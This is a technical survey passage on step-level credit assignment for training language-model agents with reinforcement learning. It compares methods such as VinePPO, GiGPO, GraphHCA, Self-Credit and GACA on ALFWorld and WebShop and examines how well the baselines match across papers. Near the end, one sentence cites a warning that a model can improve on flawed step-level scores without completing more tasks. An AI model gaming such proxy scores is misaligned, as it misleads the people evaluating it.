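PPO gives each token its own advantage by using a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected score from any point in the text. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well such a critic ranks actions. They took agents partway through tasks in ALFWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop), sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each one several times to see which did best. The critic's ranking was less accurate the further a decision was from the end of the task, and it was close to chance for the most distant third of decisions.

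Finer-grained credit assignment can perform worse than none when its estimates are poor. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on ALFWorld, PPO reached 54.4% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.1% for GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, however, PPO led by 80.4% to 73.4%. Liu and colleagues improved the critic by also training it to predict whether the task would succeed, and relied on this prediction only as far as it proved accurate. This raised success rates by at most 4.1 percentage points.

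*VinePPO* (2024) replaced the critic with sampling. A language model can resume from any point in a text if it is given the text up to there, so VinePPO samples several continuations from an intermediate step and averages their scores. If two of eight continuations succeed from the point before a step and six of eight succeed from the point after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success from 25% to 75%. In tests on mathematics problems, VinePPO consistently did better than PPO and methods that don't assign credit to individual steps. When VinePPO and PPO had the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO also scored higher on new ones.

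Evaluating steps by sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from each of 40 steps adds 320 continuations for one answer, and eight per step are still too few to detect a step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Restarting from a step is also harder for agents than for models that only write text, because giving an agent its old transcript does not restore a website or a half-edited database to its earlier state.

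The idea still works where a simulator can restore the state. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode in two and runs several continuations from the dividing point. The actions before that point get credit according to how often the continuations succeed, and each continuation gets credit according to how it compares with the others. Training starts near the end of a recorded success, and the starting point moves back as the agent improves, much like the method used for Montezuma's Revenge. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks, but this approach needs a successful example of each training task.

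### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO, a method from 2025, assigns credit to individual steps without sampling extra continuations. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, so GiGPO compares what happened after each visit. This comparison gives a step-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to the advantage from GRPO.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to cool an apple and put it on a table. In four of them it never finds the apple. In the other four it carries the apple to the fridge. Two of these four attempts succeed, and both take equally long. The table shows the credit for the action at the fridge, but only the step-level part for GiGPO and for GraphHCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues.

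| Attempt | Action at the fridge | Outcome | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | cools the apple | success | +1.73 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | cools the apple, later puts it in the wrong place | failure | −0.58 | −1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | walks away | failure | −0.58 | −1 | −1.73 |

GRPO compares each attempt with all eight, while GiGPO compares the four visits to the fridge only with each other. GiGPO can also detect a detour within a successful attempt. If the agent is in the same state 12 steps before the reward and again 2 steps before it, a discount of 0.95 gives the two visits returns of 0.54 and 0.90. GiGPO therefore scores the action that began the detour lower than the action taken on the second visit, whereas GRPO gives both the same advantage.

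But GiGPO still penalises cooling the apple in attempt 3, because that attempt later went wrong. GraphHCA avoids this by merging identical states from all the attempts into one graph. Three attempts reached the state with the cooled apple and two of them succeeded, so its estimated chance of success is 2/3. The chance at the fridge was 1/2, so cooling the apple raised it by a factor of 4/3. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this factor, about 0.29, as the credit in all three attempts. Walking away never led to success, so its estimated chance is 0, which the program replaces with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. This gives walking away a large negative credit. The table shows these credits after standardisation.

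The factor 4/3 is the ratio from hindsight credit assignment. The agent cooled the apple in all the successful attempts but in only three quarters of its visits to the fridge, so the ratio is 1 divided by 3/4. The earlier method had to learn the first of these probabilities with a separate model, but GraphHCA calculates the ratio from attempts the agent has already made. The calculation takes about 0.14 seconds in a training iteration that lasts over 200 seconds. The derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. States also have to recur, which they do more often in a small simulated kitchen than on the open web.

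### Choosing which turns get more credit

Self-Credit, from researchers at Meta and two universities, is for agents that gather more text than they can keep in view. When the text gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the turns that supplied the important evidence. These citations determine which turns can get extra credit. An agent could simply cite everything, so the training program checks each cited turn against similar turns in other attempts at the same question:

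- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite such a turn, it gets the largest increase in credit.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no increase.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, it can get a larger penalty.

Other cited turns in successful attempts get a smaller increase.

Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. Models with 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 40.6% and 47.0% of the questions correctly with Self-Credit, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% with GRPO. The GRPO agents did not write summaries, so a fairer comparison is with agents that wrote summaries but received the same credit for every turn. Those agents scored 32.1% and 36.9%. Without the penalties for turns cited only by failed attempts, Self-Credit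 scored 26.5% and 34.9%, below the agents with uniform credit.

Self-Credit needs no extra attempts or separate judge during training, but its agents took about three times as many turns as those trained with GRPO. With the larger model, the agents with summaries and uniform credit took 41 turns and Self-Credit's took 39, so longer episodes do not explain that ten-point gain. With the smaller model, the counts were 13 and 38, so the effect of finer credit is harder to isolate.

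Granularity-adaptive credit assignment (GACA) keeps both of GiGPO's advantages, one for the episode and one for the step, but changes their weights from turn to turn. It gives more weight to the step when the model's response was surprising, meaning that the model had assigned its tokens a low probability. The reasoning is that an uncertain model may be choosing between actions with different consequences, where a local comparison is more useful. With c_t for a response's surprise divided by the average for the episode,

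step weight = 0.5 + 0.25 × c_t, up to a maximum of 1.

A response of average surprise gets a weight of 0.75 on the step and 0.25 on the episode. A response twice as surprising gets all its credit from the step.

On ALFWorld, GACA reached 96.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Step-level credit alone gave 84.6%, episode-level credit alone gave 85.9%, and the best fixed mixture of the two gave 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores within each episode reduced the result to 88.5%, so it mattered which turns got which weights. The extra calculations took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second iteration.

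The program that scores the outcome can also provide finer credit. To decide whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, it may check the route, the price and whether the booking went through, then combine the results into one score. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces each check back to the actions that affected it, rather than relying only on the combined score. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% on ALFWorld, but someone has to adapt the scoring program for each kind of task.

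### How much of the gain comes from finer credit

The next table compares each method with training that gives every action in an episode the same credit. For Self-Credit, the baseline is the agent that also writes summaries. The GiGPO row uses the original results as the GACA paper quotes them.

| Method | Task | Parameters (billions) | Success with uniform credit | Success with finer credit | Gain in points |
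|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 1.5 | 72.8% | 86.7% | 13.9 |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 1.5 | 71.1% | 95.7% | 24.6 |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 7 | 73.4% | 96.9% | 23.5 |
| GraphHCA | WebShop | 1.5 | 64.1% | 81.3% | 17.2 |
| GraphHCA | WebShop | 7 | 75.4% | 82.4% | 7.0 |
| GraphHCA | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 3 | 71.1% | 84.0% | 12.9 |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 1.5 | 85.9% | 96.9% | 10.9 |
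| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 | 32.1% | 40.6% | 8.5 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 36.9% | 47.0% | 10.1 |

Finer credit helped in every row, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. GACA scores 24 points higher than the GRPO result its paper quotes from earlier work, but only 11 points higher than uniform credit under the same training conditions. More than half of the 24-point gap therefore comes from other differences, such as longer training and choosing the best of many checkpoints. The remaining 11 points are about 14 of the 128 test tasks, and they come from a single training run of GACA.

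Baselines also differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the GACA paper quotes 66.1%. This 9.3-point difference is larger than GraphHCA's 7-point gain in the same setting.

Zhang checked 42 papers for this kind of problem. Forty compared their method with one that gives every part of an episode the same credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Ten reported the variation between repeated training runs, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Zhang found that few papers on agents used the same benchmarks. Most of the late-2026 methods described here were tested on ALFWorld and WebShop, but their scores are still hard to compare when the baseline scores come from different training setups.

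### How far actions reach in the benchmarks

If delay is the main problem, finer credit assignment should help more on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues report their largest improvements over the best competing method on the two longest kinds of ALFWorld task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 47 and 44 points over GRPO on these two kinds, and 12 to 27 points on the other four.

But GRPO also failed more often on the two longest kinds of task, which left more room for improvement. GraphHCA removed 82% and 91% of the failures on those two kinds, and all the failures on two of the shorter kinds. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of the longest kinds improved less than two of the shorter ones. The gains were also smaller on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agents took about 40 turns, than on ALFWorld, though the models and questions were very different.

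Zhang estimates that the signal for each action, relative to the noise, is about 100 times weaker in a 100-turn episode than in a single-turn one, but writes elsewhere in the survey that no fixed multiplier applies to all tasks. The second claim fits the earlier corridor examples better, because extra doors made the first choice harder to judge only when they added noise to the return.

ALFWorld and WebShop episodes are not especially long, with a limit of 50 turns in ALFWorld and usually 15 in WebShop. Both give their main reward at the end, so c could be as large as the number of turns in an episode. But it may be much smaller, because agents can undo many mistakes. An agent that looks in the wrong cupboard can still succeed if it has turns to spare. Under the best policy, and without a discount, the right and wrong cupboards then have the same Q-value, and c is 1 by convention. In WebShop,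 the final purchase is decisive, but its reward comes immediately.

If there is a discount, or if the agent often runs out of turns, opening the wrong cupboard does reduce the expected return. The difference appears only at the end, so c is large again. Some of the long reach in these benchmarks therefore comes from the training settings and the agent's mistakes. A better test would include an early, irreversible choice whose effect appears much later, as in Key-to-Door. Zhang proposes shared benchmarks with decisive points of this kind, where researchers can restore the state and try each alternative.

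*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that single outcome scores become less informative as tasks get longer. It also warns that if the step-by-step scores that replace them in training and evaluation are based on the same mistaken idea of progress, a model can improve on both without finishing more tasks. The gains in the table avoid this problem because they are measured by final results.

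Nobody has yet established whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more attempts or for finer credit assignment. Zhang expects finer credit assignment to become the better choice as episodes get longer. GraphHCA and GACA involve almost no tradeoff, because both reuse attempts the agent has already made. VinePPO does involve one, because its 320 continuations for one 40-step answer contain about as much text as 160 complete answers, which GRPO could have used to learn from other questions.
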